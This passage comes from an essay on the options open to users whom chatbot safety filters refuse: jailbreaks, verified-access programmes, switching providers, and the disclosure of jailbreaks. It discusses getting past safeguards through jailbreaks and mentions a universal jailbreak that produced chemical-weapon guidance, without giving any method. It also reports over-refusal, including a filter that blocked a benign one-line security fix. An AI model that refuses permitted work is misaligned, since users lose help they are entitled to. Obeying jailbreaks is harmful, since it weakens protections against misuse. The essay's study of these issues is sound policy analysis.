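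The exemption covers only the act of bypassing the lock. The Librarian cannot exempt the distribution of tools for doing so, which a separate part of the statute forbids. Phone jailbreaking tools still circulated widely. If the law treated chatbots like phones, a refused user could legally use a jailbreak, but nobody would gain a right to publish one.

In 2024 the Librarian turned down a request to exempt researchers who bypass protections on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that an exemption wouldn't remove the obstacles, because they came from the companies' control of their platforms and not from copyright law. The decision covered only researchers, but the reasoning also applies to ordinary customers. A customer who fears losing an account needs the company to change its terms, and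 a copyright exemption wouldn't make it do so.

The larger difference between jailbreaking a phone and jailbreaking a chatbot is ownership. Someone who jailbreaks their phone alters a device they own, and they bear most of the consequences if it breaks. A chatbot runs on the developer's computers, and its user pays for access under the developer's terms. The closest equivalent to a jailbroken phone is an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and altered.

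Customers can fairly complain about a service they don't own, such as a bank or phone network, but the usual redress is a correction or refund from the provider. It is also unclear whether refusing harmless requests as a safety margin counts as a fault. Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would block many harmless requests, and a customer who knew that before paying has a weaker claim than one whose ordinary request the company had promised to answer.

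### What verified access asks for

Verified access addresses the main weakness of filters, which is that a prompt doesn't show who sent it. Anthropic says it checks identity because responsibility "starts with knowing who is using it", as quoted in TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. It gives a more specific reason for biology, saying its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

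Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the most detailed public terms, for a scheme aimed at people who do security work. Customers need a paid plan or a linked cloud account, and they apply for one of three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a vulnerability is real | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
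| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

An individual must show a physical passport, driving licence or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Organisations that want Defense Access must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that let software connect to the model, at least every seven days. Anthropic planned to tighten these rules on 15 December 2026.

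Red Team Access requires much more, including background checks and devices that the organisation controls. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for the highest tier.

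These conditions fit the risk reasonably well, because the people who ask for the most dangerous help have to prove the most. But they also exclude some legitimate users. A freelancer who tests networks for clients can't get Red Team Access, because Anthropic grants it only to organisations. Security work for clients also requires separate approval, in addition to access to the tier.

Anthropic warns that approved customers may still be blocked from work their tier allows, and it can narrow or withdraw their access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it turns down can reapply after seven days.

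### The price in privacy

Applicants give their ID to Persona, an identity verification company. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view the records when needed, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy the images. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* reports that Anthropic may use verification data to enforce its terms and investigate unlawful activity, and hasn't disclosed how long Persona keeps the documents. US authorities could also lawfully request them.

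The programme also requires Anthropic to keep customers' data so that it can watch for misuse. By default, people review conversations that its automated systems flag. Anthropic has reason to keep watching after approval, because a passport check doesn't stop a criminal from later stealing an honest customer's account, and several of the abusers in its threat report were using stolen access. But a firm that handles confidential code or medical records may be unable to accept these terms.

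Anthropic has relaxed this rule over time. In April 2026 its *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for people blocked on legitimate work, excluded organisations with an agreement that Anthropic would keep none of their data. By July these organisations could join through a separate workspace with data retention switched on, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. In November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible members who already had such an agreement could keep it when using the company's strongest security model, though the default for that model was still 30 days of retention.

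### Who has no programme to join

Anthropic's cyber programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a security specialist who asks a biology question faces the same biology filter as everyone else. Biologists waited longer for their own programme. In late August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company had just enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government, and other biology and chemistry researchers could use only its Opus models. By November, the Life Sciences Verification Program offered vetted organisations Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos 5.2, with more permissive biology safeguards.

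OpenAI's programmes are also mainly for institutions. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and it offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with it. *Trusted access for biology research* limits customers to "institutionally authorized" research described in their application. OpenAI's separate cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began by offering fewer restrictions to verified users who met certain "trust signals".

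No programme of this kind covers the novelist with the gory scene from the British survey, or a patient who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together. They have no professional status to verify, and it would be unreasonable to ask a patient for a certificate. They depend on the developer making the filter more accurate for everyone.

Verified access also gives AI companies a new kind of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which defenders get the best tools, in a field where advantage used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure. A company that sells security products could have to ask a competitor for access to the tools it needs for its work.

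Some defenders can buy security services instead of applying for loosened safeguards. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Customers on Enterprise plans can run it without loosened safeguards. Approved security firms can also use Claude for a client and deliver work that their staff have reviewed. The client gets the repair without controlling the model, which removes most of the opportunity for misuse, but these services suit companies better than individuals.

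### An engineer blocked from fixing his own product

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from 19 November by techtipsy, a senior product engineer, sharply criticises verified access. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, whether his product had any easily fixed security problems. It found an oversight that a one-line change would correct. He went ahead with the change, and then a safeguard stopped the work.

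He had been blocked this way before. When attackers are using a well-known exploit, he wants to know whether the published example code would work against his own services. He says Claude sends him to an older model, which also tries to stop him.

He had three main complaints about the verification programme:

- **The wait.** He objected to waiting several business days for an answer that might be no. Anthropic's target for the lowest tier is two days, which is a long time for someone who has just found a hole in a live product. However, an approved user waits once, whereas a user who relies on jailbreaks has to find a new one each time the developer blocks the last.
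- **The identity check.** He has described this correctly, and he doubts that the company will keep his ID from leaking.
- **Data retention.** He wrote that applicants give up any exemption from it. This was too sweeping by then, because some members could keep theirs, but other companies would still have had to give theirs up.

The stronger criticism is that he shouldn't have needed the programme for the one-line fix. Anthropic says its ordinary models can review code and patch known problems, and that customers don't need verification for everyday secure development. If his account is accurate, the block was a false refusal by the company's own standard, and asking him to apply for access left him to correct the company's mistake. Defense Access does cover work such as testing published exploits. The post gives only his side and doesn't include the exact request that triggered the filter.

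He also argued that criminals don't ask for approval, because they can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. This is largely true of routine crime, but much less so of work that needs the newest models. The argument weakens the case for safeguards, but it also weakens the case for publishing jailbreaks, because refused users can use open-weight models too. He himself used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running on servers in the European Union, to confirm the flaw, help fix it and check the repair.

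His comparison with knives, which he can buy without sending anyone his passport, is less convincing. A computer attack can hit thousands of machines at once, unlike a knife, and sellers of some dangerous chemicals do have to check their customers. The comparison works better for the one-line fix, which would have been almost no help to an attacker.

### Switching, retuning and partial answers

The engineer solved the problem by changing provider, which needed no one's permission. The switch adds no misuse, since the permissive model was already available to everyone. The first provider also loses some business, which gives it a reason to refuse less. Switching is easy for many people, since most active users in the survey by Awan and colleagues already used more than one chatbot. It can work even in a specialised field, because most of the models in RefusalBench rarely refused benign protein-design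 requests.

Switching to another model helps least when the user needs the best model. It also means trusting another company with the same code or symptoms, unless the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Models that refuse little often do so because their safeguards are weak, so a user who wants both a helpful answer and a careful company may have to choose between them.

Retuning a classifier helps the most people, because it reaches even those who never complained and requires no effort from them. But it is slow, and Anthropic's biology filter still blocked professional research after an update in August. Anthropic invites users to keep sending feedback on its safeguards but does not promise to answer it.

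A fallback or a partial answer is immediate and may be enough for a simple question, but a user who needs the missing detail still has to go elsewhere.

| Remedy | Speed | Cost to the user | Privacy | Who it can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak | Minutes, if a working one exists | No fee, but a risk of losing the account | No ID; the developer may see the prompt | Anyone who finds it, including misusers |
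| Verified access | Days to weeks | Usually a paid plan, and paperwork | ID checks and, for most, stored data | Mainly professionals in security and the life sciences |
| Retuned classifier | Weeks to months | None | Nothing extra | Everyone except people whose work stays blocked |
| Another provider | Often minutes | Sometimes a second subscription | Another company sees the data | Anyone whose task a more permissive model can do |
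| Fallback or partial answer | Immediate | None | Nothing extra | People who don't need the missing detail |

A published jailbreak is no faster than switching to a second provider, and switching carries no risk of a ban for breaking the first provider's rules. The jailbreak is better only for a user who needs one particular model and can't get verified access to it. One example is a freelance security tester who needs the strongest model to write exploits. But the jailbreak that would help this tester is also one of the more dangerous kinds to publish.

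### Reporting a jailbreak privately

Someone who stumbles on a jailbreak while trying to get a harmless answer can report it to the developer. Developers usually respond by blocking the method, so the reporter loses the workaround. Reporting would help refused users only if the developer saw that the refused request was harmless and decided to allow it.

Many people can't even make the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which accepted selected researchers, required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and graded their findings by criteria they couldn't see. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 was more open. Anyone could submit without an NDA, tell other companies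 about the jailbreak, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but it paid nothing.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) each either excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programme or had no programme. Google's reason was that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

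Personal contacts at AI companies help, but not enough. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. A company has some reason to play down a jailbreak, because admitting a serious one damages its reputation. It may even prefer not to acknowledge the report, since a written record could help someone sue it for negligence. Some researchers respond by publishing on X.

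Barton-Cooper and Gleave have tried private reporting and make a fair argument that it works badly, though FAR.AI would probably gain from a better-funded system. They still think it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly before the developer has fixed it. They want NDAs that expire or allow a general description after a fix, public criteria for severity, and an independent body that receives reports, grades them and gives every affected company a limited time to act. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers at several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, but it depends on the companies' cooperation.

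All these channels are for reporting outputs that a system should have blocked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe none for reporting wrongful refusals. The labels they mention on Google's feedback button, for example, are for unsafe or harmful answers. Anthropic's form for blocked security work comes closest, but it is an application for looser safeguards for the applicant, not a request to correct the filter for everyone. An independent body could accept both kinds of report and publish how long each fix took and how many harmless requests it had blocked.

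Until such a body exists, refused users can publish the refusal instead of a jailbreak. The engineer's post, for example, describes what the safeguard blocked and names a model that completed the task, without giving attackers a new method. The public jokes about Fable 5's biology filter probably also put pressure on Anthropic. A shared, dated collection of harmless requests that each model refused would be harder to dismiss than one angry post, and developers could use it as test data when they retrain their classifiers.
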